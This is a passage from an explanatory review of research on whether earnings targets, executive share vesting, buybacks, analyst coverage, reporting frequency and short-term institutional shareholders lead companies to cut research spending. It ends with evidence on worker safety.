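On average, the suspects are $3.2 million below the norm and the other companies are $3.2 million above it. The two-step method therefore measures a gap of $6.4 million, which is more than a third smaller than the true cut of $10 million. Comparing suspects directly with other companies with the same sales gives the correct figure. When researchers add further controls in the second step, as Roychowdhury did, the method can overstate or understate the cut, and can even show a gap where no company has cut.

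Terry avoids most of this by comparing a company's research growth with that company's own average, so an old company that always spends little does not look as if it has made a cut. His method still has a milder form of the two-step problem. A company that holds back its research every year lowers its own average, which hides its cuts and would tend to make his estimate too small.

### Relabelled costs and restored budgets

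Companies might also lower their reported research spending by relabeling costs rather than cutting research. Terry's figures for other kinds of spending make this less likely. If companies that just met their forecast had moved research costs into overheads, their overheads should have grown faster than usual, but overheads also grew more slowly. If they had recorded research equipment as a long-term asset, capital spending should have jumped. Terry found no sign of that, though his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small rise.

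Companies can still relabel some research costs. A company can treat a cost as part of producing its goods, which delays the deduction until it sells them. American companies can also record some software development as an asset. But most research costs are hard to relabel in these ways, as Terry argues, and relabelling would not explain the later fall in patents.

The next year's budget helps show why a manager cut spending. Suppose a company cuts its research budget from $59 million to $56.5 million and just meets its target. If the manager only needed the two cents, she has reason to restore the money the next year, but if she was closing poor projects, the budget should stay down. The low spending that Roychowdhury measured tends to last, which counts against the view that managers cut only to meet the target.

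But a manager may have made a lasting cut to meet a target. Restoring the budget makes the next target harder to reach, so the manager may put it off again, and by then some of the scientists may have left. A recovery doesn't prove that the cut was opportunistic either, since spending also dips and recovers when one project ends a few months before the next begins. A reversal is stronger evidence of opportunism if the company would have missed its target without the cut.

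### What is left of the findings

Roychowdhury's result for barely profitable companies is the most doubtful. It depends on a crude model of normal spending and was never statistically significant for research alone. It also concerns a target, avoiding a loss, where annual American earnings no longer bunch. Gunny measured research cuts separately, but she too had to estimate what companies would normally have spent.

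The step in research growth that Terry found at earnings forecasts holds up better. Scaling and fixed differences in strategy cannot easily explain it, and the bunching of earnings at forecasts has lasted longer than the bunching at zero. But Terry cannot rule out selection, because some companies may have met the forecast by other means in a year when their research happened to be slowing. To rule that out, researchers need cases in which the pressure on managers changed for reasons the managers did not control.

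## What happens to investment when the pressure on managers changes?

Chief executives tend to cut investment in quarters when more of their own shares become free to sell, and companies that buy back shares to reach an EPS target invest less over the following year. In both cases, the pressure changed mostly for reasons unrelated to the company's research prospects, so these studies are stronger evidence that pressure causes the cuts than a gap at the target is. Studies of how many analysts follow a company and how often it must report have produced conflicting results.

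### Quarters when the chief executive's shares vest

Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and share options, which they cannot sell or use until the award vests on a set date. A chief executive who is about to sell wants a high share price this quarter, even if that means a lower price in later years. In Stein's formula, π represents this pressure.

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) measured this pressure by the value of the shares and options due to vest in each quarter. Actual sales would be a poor measure, because a chief executive who learns that the company's prospects are bad may sell her shares and cut investment for that reason alone. Vesting dates mostly follow from awards that boards made years earlier, so this quarter's bad news cannot have determined them.

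They weighted each option by how much its value moves with the share price. An option that gains 60 cents when the share gains $1 counts as 0.6 of a share. If 50,000 of these options and 10,000 ordinary shares vest while the share price is $20, the measure is $800,000, close to the sample average of $785,000. Nothing vested in 62% of quarters.

The sample covered 26,724 quarters at American companies between 2006 and 2010, and the main regression was:

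ΔINV_q = α + β·VESTING_q + γ·CONTROLS_q₋₁ + ε_q

ΔINV is the change in investment since the previous quarter, as a share of the company's assets. β is negative if companies cut investment more when more equity vests. The controls include the company's cash, its recent share returns and the rest of the chief executive's pay. Edmans and colleagues also controlled for each company's average, so the estimate compares quarters when a company had more equity vesting with quarters when the same company had less.

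Investment growth fell on all five measures, including research alone and capital spending alone, when more of managers' equity vested. For a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity, growth in research plus net capital spending fell by 0.2% of assets at an annual rate. That is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company. In quarters with more vesting, companies were also more likely to beat the consensus earnings forecast by a narrow margin but no more likely to beat it by a wide one, which links the cuts to the target.

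A company announces a quarter's earnings after the quarter ends, so a chief executive who wants to profit from a cut sooner has to tell investors in advance that earnings will be good. Edmans and colleagues found that companies issued more positive earnings guidance, meaning public statements about coming results, when more equity vested. Share prices rose an average of 2.5% around such guidance. Chief executives sold an average of $958,414 of equity in the 20 trading days after it, so the rise was worth about $24,000 to them.

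That is a small reward. The average chief executive in the sample also held about $5.7 million of unvested equity, and a cut that lowered the share price by 0.5% in the long run would cost her about $28,000 on those holdings. She may gain in other ways, since guidance is only one way to talk up the price. But for a typical chief executive, the incentive looks strong enough to explain delays and cuts that do little damage, and too weak to explain cuts that do serious damage.

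Investment growth partly rebounded over the next three quarters, which also suggests delay, although not every measure showed the rebound clearly. Other costs did not fall relative to sales, and sales did not grow faster. Edmans and colleagues take this as evidence, though far from decisive, that the cuts were not part of a wider drive for efficiency.

If the result arose because boards timed shares to vest when they expected good projects to run out, they would have had to predict a lull in a particular quarter several years ahead. The result also survived when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards at least two years old. Some awards vest when the company reaches a profit goal, so an investment cut could cause the vesting, but the result also held for awards that vest purely with time.

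Seasonal patterns in investment are harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the companies that granted restricted shares more than once, 83% had made repeated grants in the same month, so their shares tend to vest at the same time every year. If a company always starts fewer projects in that quarter, its investment would fall as the shares vested and recover afterwards even if the chief executive felt no pressure. The main regressions adjust for seasonal patterns that all companies share but not for those specific to one company, which is probably their main weakness.

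### An accounting rule that released executives' options early

In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner studied an accounting rule change that led hundreds of companies to change vesting dates. Until 2004, American companies did not have to subtract the cost of share options from profit. The FASB then adopted FAS 123-R, which required them to do so, even for options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect.

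Ladika and Sautner count 723 companies that did this. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%, the largest drop at these companies in ten years. Sautner (2016), in *Do top executives behave myopically?*, puts the average accounting saving at 23% of net income. To report higher profit, the boards had given up much of what tied their executives to the company's future.

Companies chose whether to speed up vesting, and those that did may have differed from the rest in their investment plans. Ladika and Sautner therefore relied on differences in the deadline, which depended on when a company's financial year ended. The rule applied from the first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, so a company whose year ended in December had to speed up vesting by the end of 2005, while one whose year ended in March could wait until March 2006. Most companies had chosen their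 year-end long before anybody proposed the rule.

Companies with the earlier deadline were much more likely to speed up the vesting of options in 2005, and Ladika and Sautner found that they also cut investment more that year. Total investment, meaning capital spending plus research, fell by $14 million at the median company that sped up vesting. Over the next year, chief executives at these companies exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares. According to Sautner, the rate of voluntary departures among chief executives rose from 6.9% to 11%, so more of them had left before any long-term costs could appear.

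The $14 million figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. In an earlier draft, Ladika and Sautner (2014) estimated the cut at $3 million, although they counted only capital spending and measured it against the industry average. The estimated fall in research in that draft was 1.62 standard errors from zero, which is not statistically significant at the usual level. The evidence that executives cut research is therefore weaker than the evidence that they cut investment as a whole.

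The design works only if the deadline affected investment solely by changing when options vested. That is doubtful, because the same rule also required companies to count new option grants as an expense. A company with a June year-end had to start subtracting that expense from profit in July 2005, many months before a company with a March year-end. Its managers could have cut investment to make up for the lower profit, whether or not their own options had vested. Ladika and Sautner found no difference in investment between the two sets of companies before the rule. That makes a permanent difference between them unlikely, but data from before the rule cannot rule out a direct effect of the rule itself.

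Even so, this study and the one by Edmans and colleagues support each other because they have different weaknesses. A company's yearly routine cannot explain a one-off change in 2005. In the Edmans study, investment moved with vesting dates in the years up to 2010, which FAS 123-R cannot explain.

### Buying back shares to reach the forecast

A company can also raise EPS by reducing the number of its shares. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, give the example of a company with one billion shares and a forecast of $3.00 per share. Its manager learns that earnings will be $2.99 per share. If the company spends $600 million on its own shares at $60 each, 990 million shares remain. The company loses about $5 million of after-tax interest on that cash, which leaves earnings of $2,984.75 million, or $3.01 per share.

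The buyback takes far more cash than cutting research. With tax at 30%, the same company could gain two cents per share by cancelling about $29 million of research. But the $600 million goes to shareholders, so it isn't lost in the way that a cancelled project is. Any harm comes from what the company can no longer pay for.

Companies with few good projects tend to invest little and buy back shares, so a simple correlation between buybacks and low investment is weak evidence that one causes the other. To avoid this problem, Almeida and colleagues calculated what each company's EPS would have been without a buyback, then compared companies whose figure was just below the forecast with those whose figure was just above it. The chance of a buyback large enough to add at least a cent to EPS was around 3.5% for companies just below the forecast and under 1.5% for those just above.

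This improves on Terry's sorting of companies by reported earnings, because a company heading for $2.99 stays in the group that was about to miss its target, even if a buyback lets it report $3.01.

The full sample held 385,488 company-quarters from 1988 to 2010, though the main comparison used only those close to the forecast. Almeida and colleagues compared average spending over the four quarters after the buyback quarter with the four quarters before it. Relative to companies just above the forecast, those that would have just missed cut:

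- capital spending by about 10% of the sample average
- jobs by about 5%
- research by about 3%

The two groups had shown no systematic differences in these items beforehand.

Capital spending fell by more than research, the opposite of what Terry found around the earnings forecast. The two studies may have observed managers at different moments. A manager who is still trying to reach a target needs profit, so she cuts research rather than capital spending. One who has already spent heavily on a buyback needs cash, which she can save just as well by cancelling a machine as by cutting research. Consistent with this, companies' cash holdings also fell, and they did not borrow more or issue more shares to pay for the buybacks.

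A shortage of cash cannot fully explain the cuts, though. One estimate is that each extra dollar of buybacks reduced capital spending by about 30 cents a quarter. Over four quarters that is $1.20, more than the dollar spent on buybacks, even before counting any fall in research or jobs. Either the estimate is too large or something besides the buyback also led these companies to cut.

The weak point of the design is its assumption that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the forecast. A manager who sees that she is about to miss may arrange a buyback and also decide to cut costs for the coming year. Almeida and colleagues tested this by looking at companies that were too short of money to buy back many shares. These companies have the same reason to cut costs after a near miss, but the study found no significant fall in their investment or employment, which is good evidence that buybacks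 matter.

They also found the effects came mainly from companies that mentioned EPS in the documents they send to shareholders before annual meetings. That test is less helpful because managers who care about EPS are more likely to respond to a near miss in every way open to them.

Some companies just above the forecast may have reached it by cutting research during the quarter. If those cuts lasted, they would have lowered research in the comparison group and made the estimated effect too small. Almeida and colleagues left the buyback quarter out of their comparison, and controlling for accounting adjustments did not change their results. *Innovation under Pressure* has since used the same design to study companies' later innovation.

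### When a company loses an analyst

Analysts might raise or lower investment. Their forecasts give managers a target to meet, but their reports also help investors understand projects that will not pay off for years, which makes those projects easier to fund. To test whether analysts cause changes in investment, researchers have studied closures and mergers of brokerage houses, which employ most of these analysts. When a brokerage shuts its research department for its own business reasons, the companies it covered lose an analyst through no action of their own.

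In *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage*, He and Tian (2012) identified 59 brokerages that disappeared from a database of forecasts between 1993 and 2005. They matched companies that lost exactly one analyst with up to three similar companies that lost none, and compared patents in the two years before and after. The final sample had 773 cases of a company losing an analyst.

| | Patents a year beforehand | Change afterwards | Change in % |
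|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that lost an analyst | 12.3 | −0.81 | −6.6% |
| Similar companies that did not | 14.4 | −2.84 | −19.7% |

The difference between the two changes is 2.03 patents a year, or about 13 percentage points. He and Tian concluded that pressure from analysts holds innovation back, and kept that conclusion in the version accepted for publication.

But the change in patenting at companies that lost an analyst was too small to distinguish from zero. The result comes from a steep fall in patenting at companies that kept their analysts. Most of the brokerages disappeared between 1999 and 2001, when the dotcom boom ended and patenting dropped generally. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that patenting would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups. Patenting had moved in parallel in the two groups for three years beforehand, which supports the assumption,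 but the crash could still have affected them differently.

Derrien and Kecskés (2013), in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks*, used the same kind of event and found that companies invested less after losing an analyst. Compared with similar companies, their investment fell by 1.9% of assets and the money they raised by 2.0% of assets. Derrien and Kecskés argue that investors know less about a company with fewer analysts and so charge it more for capital. Their method works only if a brokerage's closure affects the companies it covered solely through the lost analyst. If the closure also made a company's shares harder to trade or its financing harder to arrange, the estimate would include those effects too.

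Both results could be right if companies innovate in ways that the accounts treat differently. *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage* (Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats, 2017) studied 3,457 American companies from 1990 to 2012. When more analysts followed a company, it spent less on its own research, but it bought innovative companies more often and put more money into start-ups through its own venture fund. Companies usually record such purchases as assets, so the purchases lower current profit much less than research does. Analysts can also value an acquisition more easily than a secret research project. If this explanation is right, a company that lost an analyst would be under less pressure to cut its own research but would find acquisitions harder to finance.

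Guo and colleagues also found that the negative link between analysts and patents was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for research spending, acquisitions and venture investments. Analysts could still harm innovation, because if they reduce patents by leading companies to cut research, comparing companies with equal research spending removes that effect. Companies that cut research while more analysts followed them later produced more patents, which is harder to reconcile with the pressure view.

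Evidence from China goes against He and Tian more directly. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, Wang, Liu and Luo (2025) found that after brokerage closures and mergers, Chinese companies invested less in innovation and produced fewer and poorer innovations. The loss of analysts who had written about innovation accounted for the fall. In their 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner found that the investment cuts were concentrated at companies that few analysts followed, which is a further hint that analysts can restrain managers.

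The number of analysts is a crude measure of pressure to meet a target. If ten analysts follow a company and one leaves, the other nine still produce a consensus forecast, and the manager still has to meet it. The company has certainly lost only one source of information for investors. He and Tian's effect was larger at companies that lost their only analyst, which fits the pressure explanation better because the forecast itself disappears. But these companies are unusual, so we can infer little from them about large companies with many analysts.

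### Reporting less often

Governments have also changed how often companies must publish their results. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, as they moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. Because companies moved at different times, the researchers could compare those that had just started reporting more often with those that hadn't. More frequent reporting led to a large decline in investment, and the researchers thought the most likely reason was short-sighted management.

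The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have invested alike, which is uncertain because some companies had chosen to report more often before any rule required it. The study period also ended before the 1974 rule on research costs, and before consensus forecasts and share-based pay took their present form. The study measured investment as spending on physical assets, so it provides no direct evidence about research.

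In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no such decline in the United Kingdom, where investment did not change significantly when quarterly reports became mandatory in 2007. The requirement ended in 2014, but fewer than one in ten companies had stopped issuing the reports by the end of 2015. Those that stopped did not invest more afterwards, and fewer analysts covered them.

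The British rule was a weak test because companies could meet it with a written description of their trading and no earnings figures, so many managers never faced a quarterly EPS number. Companies that had to start reporting in 2007 did so just before the financial crisis, and the comparison is valid only if the crisis hit them no harder than it hit companies already reporting quarterly. The later result comes from a small group of companies that chose to stop quarterly reporting.

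On 5 May 2026 the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed letting listed companies report every half-year instead of every quarter. The American study gives some reason to expect that companies that switch would invest more. The British study suggests that few would switch, perhaps because they would lose analysts' attention, and that those that did would invest much as before. Neither study supports a confident forecast for research spending.

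Companies that switched to half-yearly reporting would still have a target to meet every six months, and cutting research would still help them meet it. Managers would face half as many deadlines and have longer to make up for a bad month, which should lead to fewer hasty cuts. But companies could keep publishing quarterly figures voluntarily, analysts could keep forecasting them, and chief executives would still have shares that vest on a particular date.

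Making the change optional would also make its effect harder to measure. Companies with long research projects and patient shareholders might be the first to switch, and they would probably have invested more than others anyway. Researchers would have a much better test if the SEC set different starting dates for otherwise similar companies, as FAS 123-R happened to do.

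## Do short-term shareholders make research cuts more likely?

Short-term shareholders probably make research cuts more likely at companies close to an earnings target, at least when they own an unusually large part of the shares. It is much less certain that they reduce research in general. Some studies found that companies with more short-term shareholders spend slightly more on research or produce more patents.

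Most of the evidence concerns institutional investors, meaning the mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and banks that invest other people's money. Institutions owned 10% of the shares in American listed companies in 1970 and more than 60% by the end of 2005 (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2008, *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*). Critics in the 1980s feared that growing institutional ownership would make company managers short-sighted. They argued that clients judge fund managers on recent returns, so funds would sell at the first sign of lower earnings, and companies would cut research to prevent this. Others expected institutional ownership to make research cuts less likely, because professional investors know more than individuals do and are less likely to mistake a cut for good news.

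### Transient, dedicated and quasi-indexing institutions

American institutions that manage more than $100 million of shares must report their holdings every quarter. The accounting researcher Brian Bushee used these reports to sort institutions by how they trade, a method he explains in *Identifying and Attracting the “Right” Investors* (2004).

To see how stable an institution's holdings are, he measured the share of its portfolio that it sells each quarter and the share of its stocks that it has held for at least two years. To see how large its stakes are, he measured the average percentage it owns of each company, the share of its stocks in which it owns more than 5%, and the average amount it has invested in each company. He combined these overlapping measures into one score for stability and one for stake size. A technique called cluster analysis, which puts similar cases together,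 then gave him three groups:

- Transient institutions trade often and own small stakes in many companies.
- Dedicated institutions own large stakes in a few companies and keep them.
- Quasi-indexers own small stakes in many companies but rarely trade, much like a fund that tracks an index.

Bushee gives an example of each, using averages for 2001. They are Numeric Investors, a fund manager that picks shares with quantitative methods; Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company; and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees.

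| | Numeric (transient) | Berkshire Hathaway (dedicated) | CalPERS (quasi-indexer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio sold each quarter | 73.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of stocks held for two years or more | 25.1% | 75.0% | 98.1% |
| Average stake in a company | 0.4% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Number of stocks | 501 | 26 | 1,988 |

Between 1983 and 2002, 31% of institutions were transient, 8% were dedicated and 61% were quasi-indexers. An institution's legal form is a poor guide to its type. Investment advisers, which include mutual fund companies, were the most likely to be transient, but only 37% of them were. Among banks, 11% were transient.

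The sorting is rough. The reports combine all the funds in a family, so a long-term fund can count as transient because the family's other funds trade quickly. Some institutions also switch type from year to year. In the notes to Wharton's *Institutional Investor Classification Data*, Bushee warns that a company can therefore appear to gain transient owners when nobody has traded its shares. Researchers can avoid this by giving each institution the same type in every year, whichever is most common for it.

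### When a research cut would save the year's earnings

Bushee first tested whether ownership affects research cuts in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998). He selected companies from 1983 to 1994 that were heading for lower earnings than the year before but could prevent the fall by cutting research, like the $13 million company in the earlier example.

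He then used a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In outline, it has this form:

P(cut) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b·INST + controls

P(cut) is the probability that a company cuts research, and INST is the fraction of its shares that institutions own. If b is negative, companies with a larger share of institutional ownership are less likely to cut research.

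Bushee found that when institutions owned more of a company, its managers were less likely to cut research to prevent a fall in earnings. He concluded that institutions usually understand that profit gained by cutting productive research is a bad sign, so managers have less to gain from the cut.

Managers were significantly more likely to cut research when an extremely high proportion of their company was owned by institutions that had high turnover and engaged in momentum trading (buying shares that have been rising). Otherwise, institutional ownership reduced the pressure to cut. Bushee later dropped the momentum measures to let researchers use his classification more widely, so the transient institutions in later studies are not quite the same group.

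The test counts a $100,000 cut in a company's research budget the same as a cut of half the budget. It can therefore show that ownership changes the chance of a cut, but not how much companies cut.

Wahal and McConnell (2000), in *Do institutional investors exacerbate managerial myopia?*, offered another explanation for Bushee's finding about institutions as a whole. Institutions might already have pushed companies into spending little on research, so those companies made fewer cuts when earnings fell because they had less to cut. But Wahal and McConnell also found that companies with more institutional owners spent more on research, which counts against this explanation.

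Managers have particular reason to worry about transient owners. Bushee describes a study by Bin Ke and Kathy Petroni of companies whose run of rising earnings ended. Transient institutions had bought heavily during the run, and they often began selling as early as three months before the company announced the bad news. Dedicated institutions and quasi-indexers tended to keep their shares throughout.

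### How the market prices companies with transient owners

In *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?* (2001), Bushee tested whether share prices put too much weight on near-term profit when transient institutions own a lot of the company. He used 10,380 firm-years from 1980 to 1992 and divided each company's value into three parts:

Value = BV + PVAX + PVTV

BV is book value, the company's assets minus its debts in the accounts. PVAX is the present value of the abnormal earnings analysts forecast for the next four years, and PVTV is the present value of everything they expect after that. Abnormal earnings are profit beyond the return investors require. If book value is $10 per share and investors require a 10% return, they require earnings of $1.00 per share, so earnings of $1.50 would include 50 cents of abnormal earnings.

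All three parts are in today's money, so an extra dollar of any of them should add a dollar to the share price. Bushee compared the 10% of companies with the highest transient ownership to those where no type of institution had unusually high ownership.

| Increase in share price for each extra dollar of | No unusually high ownership | Highest transient ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the next four years' earnings | $1.18 | $1.58 |
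| Value from later years | $0.65 | $0.52 |

The share prices of companies with many transient owners reflected near-term earnings more heavily than other companies' prices did, and distant earnings less. But the figures for the other companies also differed from $1.00, probably because the forecasts measured investors' expectations imperfectly. The 40-cent difference in the first row is only weakly significant.

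Bushee therefore looked at how the shares performed afterwards. If investors had paid too much for near-term earnings, the shares should have done badly once those earnings arrived. After allowing for other factors, a strategy of buying companies with high near-term value and many transient owners, and betting against companies with little of either, lost about 14.5% over two years. The same strategy using distant value instead of near-term value gained about 22.5%. Both results fit the idea that the market had mispriced these companies, although after three years the loss on the first strategy was no longer distinguishable from zero.

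If transient owners make share prices depend too heavily on near-term earnings, managers have more reason to cut research. A rise in α₀, the weight on current earnings in Stein's formula, would have much the same effect.

Transient institutions also tended to own slightly larger stakes in companies whose value lay in the near term. A shift of 10% of a company's price from the distant part to the near-term part was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more transient ownership, compared with an average of 7.2%. Transient institutions also owned more of companies that spent heavily on research. By Wahal and McConnell's reasoning, those companies had more room to cut research, which could explain part of Bushee's 1998 finding about transient owners.

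### Do short-term investors cause the cuts or see them coming?

Transient institutions try to profit by predicting earnings. A fund that expects a company to report a higher profit, perhaps because its managers are cutting costs, will buy the shares beforehand. High transient ownership would then come before research cuts without causing them. Ke and Petroni's results suggest that these institutions predict well enough for this to be a serious problem.

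Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2020), in *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, looked for an event that brings in short-term investors for a different reason. They studied companies that had grown large enough to join the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. After a company joined, transient ownership rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 8.5%, and stayed higher. They then compared companies where transient ownership had risen a lot with companies where it had risen little, before and after they joined.

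At companies with a large rise in transient ownership, research rates fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the others, and earnings before interest and tax rose by 4.7% of assets. Neither change reversed in later years. The fall in research remained when the researchers controlled for changes in index-tracking ownership and in the number of analysts.

The share prices of companies that cut research rose and then fell back. In the year they joined the index, their ratio of market value to book value was 1.5 higher than that of other companies, or an extra $150 million for a company with a book value of $100 million. The difference came mainly from companies with a large rise in transient ownership. It began to shrink the following year, and then shrank faster. Cremers and colleagues argue that investors first mistook the higher earnings for good news and only gradually understood the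 harm done by cutting research. If the companies had been cutting waste, their valuations should have held up.

The design only partly settles whether transient ownership is the cause. Joining the index explains why transient ownership rises on average, but every company in the comparison joined, so it doesn't explain why transient funds bought much more of some companies than others. The funds may have picked the companies whose earnings they expected to grow.

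The size of the rise in earnings makes this more plausible. If research, like earnings, is measured as a share of assets, a fall of 1.3 points accounts for little more than a quarter of a 4.7-point rise in earnings. The rest must have come from other savings or better business, and a fund that expected business to improve would have bought more shares. A company's research rate can also fall because the company grows while its research spending stays the same.

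The later fall in valuations is open to a similar doubt. Companies enter this index from below after their market value has risen, and unusually high valuations often fall back. The companies that cut research started with higher valuations than the rest, so their valuations might have fallen more even without the cuts.

Evidence from two events involving mutual funds is less open to this objection. In September 2003, American regulators began investigating several fund families for illegal trading practices. Clients withdrew money, which forced the funds to sell shares in companies unconnected to the scandal. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) found that the more of a company's shares these funds owned, the more likely the company became to meet or narrowly beat the consensus forecast by cutting research. A one-standard-deviation increase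 in that ownership raised the probability by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 11.2%. An effect that large is hard to take at face value, but its direction supports the idea that shareholder pressure can lead to cuts.

The scandal put selling pressure on companies without making their owners focus more on the short term. A 2004 SEC rule came closer to doing that by requiring mutual funds to disclose their holdings every quarter instead of every six months, which gave fund managers more reason to care about short-term results. Aghamolla and colleagues found that companies were also more likely to reach the forecast by cutting research if funds affected by the rule owned more of their shares. The funds did not choose to report more often, so it is harder to argue that they simply became short-term investors in companies that were already about to cut research.

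Aghamolla and colleagues argue that after the scandal, managers of sound companies cut research to show investors that the fall in the share price was temporary. They therefore do not regard all these cuts as short-sighted.

### Studies that find more research and more patents

Wahal and McConnell compared research spending at more than 2,500 American companies from 1988 to 1994. They measured research as a fraction of sales and subtracted the median for the company's industry. They divided institutional investors into five equal groups by how quickly they traded. In 1991, the fastest-trading group held a share for less than five months on average.

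Companies in which this group owned more shares spent slightly more on research in the following year. Ten percentage points more ownership was associated with extra research spending equal to 0.06% of sales. For a company with $100 million of sales and a $3 million research budget, that is $60,000, or 2% of the budget. The link with spending on plants and equipment was stronger, with the same difference in ownership associated with extra spending equal to about 9% of what a typical company spent.

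For institutions as a whole, Wahal and McConnell calculate that raising ownership from 12.6% to 48.1% would add $78,000 to the same $3 million research budget. That figure seems to contain an error, because their coefficient of 0.074 implies extra research worth 2.6% of sales, or $2.6 million, which would nearly double the budget. Both figures suggest a positive effect, but neither is a reliable estimate of its size.

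Cause is hard to establish here too, because Wahal and McConnell had no outside event that changed ownership by fast-trading institutions. Those institutions may buy growing companies that were about to spend more on research anyway. When Wahal and McConnell looked at changes instead of levels, research rose a little after the fastest traders had increased their ownership, but the rise was too small to distinguish from zero.

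Aghion and colleagues studied patents at 803 companies between 1991 and 1999, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. Ten percentage points more institutional ownership was associated with about 7% more citation-weighted patents, or 188 a year instead of 176 for the average company. Institutional ownership had only a small effect on research spending, so most of the difference came from more innovation per dollar. Using Bushee's classification, they found that dedicated and transient owners had equally positive effects and quasi-indexers had none.

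They attribute the link to the risk that innovation poses to a chief executive's career. A good project can fail through bad luck, and the board may blame her for it. Large investors who follow the company closely have reason to find out what went wrong, which gives her some protection. Consistent with this, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profit when institutions owned more of the company. If the same is true when a company narrowly misses its earnings target, institutional owners would weaken one of the motives for cutting research that Terry's results suggest.

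Aghion and colleagues used additions to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to check whether institutions had simply bought the most innovative companies. Joining the index raises institutional ownership, because many funds track it or compare their returns with it. The firm that runs the index says it does not choose companies for their investment potential. Institutional ownership still had a positive effect on innovation in this test. But index trackers usually resemble quasi-indexers, the type that had no effect on innovation in the same study. The test therefore supports the finding about institutions as a whole much better than the finding about transient owners, which comes from the 2008 working paper and could still reflect which companies those owners chose.

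In *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?*, Jiang, John, Wang and colleagues (2023) first found that companies with more transient owners had fewer patents and citations. Other differences between companies could explain this, so they looked at periods when transient owners were paying less attention. For example, a fund that owns shares in a software company and several oil producers will probably watch the software company less closely when oil prices collapse.

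Innovation fell when transient owners were distracted, and it fell more at companies that few analysts followed. If these owners mainly pushed managers to cut research, it should have risen. Jiang and colleagues conclude that transient owners monitor managers and that this helps innovation. But they compared attentive transient owners with distracted ones, so we can't tell from their test whether a company would do better with patient owners. Innovation may also have fallen because the funds sold the company's shares to cover losses elsewhere, and the lower share price made research harder to fund.

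Short-term shareholders may be useful when a company needs to change direction. Aghamolla and colleagues cite Giannetti and Yu (2021), who identify settings where these shareholders helped companies adjust efficiently. In those settings, a research cut could be part of a sensible response to a changed market.

### Cuts near a target, average spending and patents

Some of these results are compatible because they measure different things. For example, a company with many transient owners might normally spend $63 million a year on research but cut it to $59 million one year in five to meet an earnings target, while a company with patient owners spends $60 million every year. The first company is more likely to cut research when its earnings are at risk, which is consistent with Bushee's finding. It also spends more on average, $62.2 million a year, which is consistent with Wahal and McConnell's.

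The first company could easily have more patents as well. Its cut of about 6% of its budget would, by Terry's estimate, reduce innovation by only about 2.5%. Ordinary differences between companies would hide an effect that small, so a study of patents could find nothing wrong even if managers were regularly cutting research to meet targets.

The results of Cremers and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Wahal and McConnell. Both looked at research spending in general, but Cremers and colleagues found a lasting fall after transient ownership rose, while Wahal and McConnell found no fall after fast-trading institutions bought more shares. The results may differ because Cremers and colleagues studied small companies that had just entered an index, and a few funds may have more influence over such companies. Even the simple correlation with transient ownership is positive in one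 patent study and negative in the other. That correlation probably depends on the sample and the controls, so it is weak evidence for either side.

Wahal and McConnell also acknowledged that they studied the kinds of investment that were "easiest" to analyse. None of these ownership studies measured less visible spending, such as staff development, where Stein's model predicts more harm.

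## What else do firms cut to meet a target?

Companies that only just meet analysts' forecasts have higher injury rates and release more toxic chemicals than other companies, which suggests that some managers also cut spending on safety and pollution control. Companies seldom report this spending, so researchers have measured injuries and emissions instead, although both can rise for other reasons. The evidence on advertising and prices is more mixed.

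### Worker safety

Managers can easily cut back on safety. Contracts fix what a company owes its staff, lenders and suppliers, but rarely how often it holds safety meetings or replaces old machinery. The benefits of safety spending are also hard to quantify, so a manager who needs savings may struggle to defend it.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them by a wider margin. They used injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, had collected from individual factories and stores. The data covered 35,350 establishment-years (one site in one year) at 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, and included injuries that required time off or professional medical attention.

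About one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The first rate is roughly 12% higher. When Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, it was still 5% to 15% higher.

Caskey and Ozel found higher injury rates at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. Ordinary changes in business don't easily explain this pattern. If strong orders raised profit and also led to overtime and more injuries, injury rates should be highest at companies that beat the forecast comfortably. If struggling companies neglected safety, the rates should be highest at those that missed.

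*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes how pursuing an earnings target could lead to injuries. At companies that just met the forecast, higher output per employee was associated with more injuries, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Cuts in discretionary spending were also associated with more injuries, as we would expect if managers had cut training and supervision. But discretionary spending includes much besides safety, so this is indirect evidence that safety budgets fell. The extra work could have caused injuries even if safety spending stayed the same.

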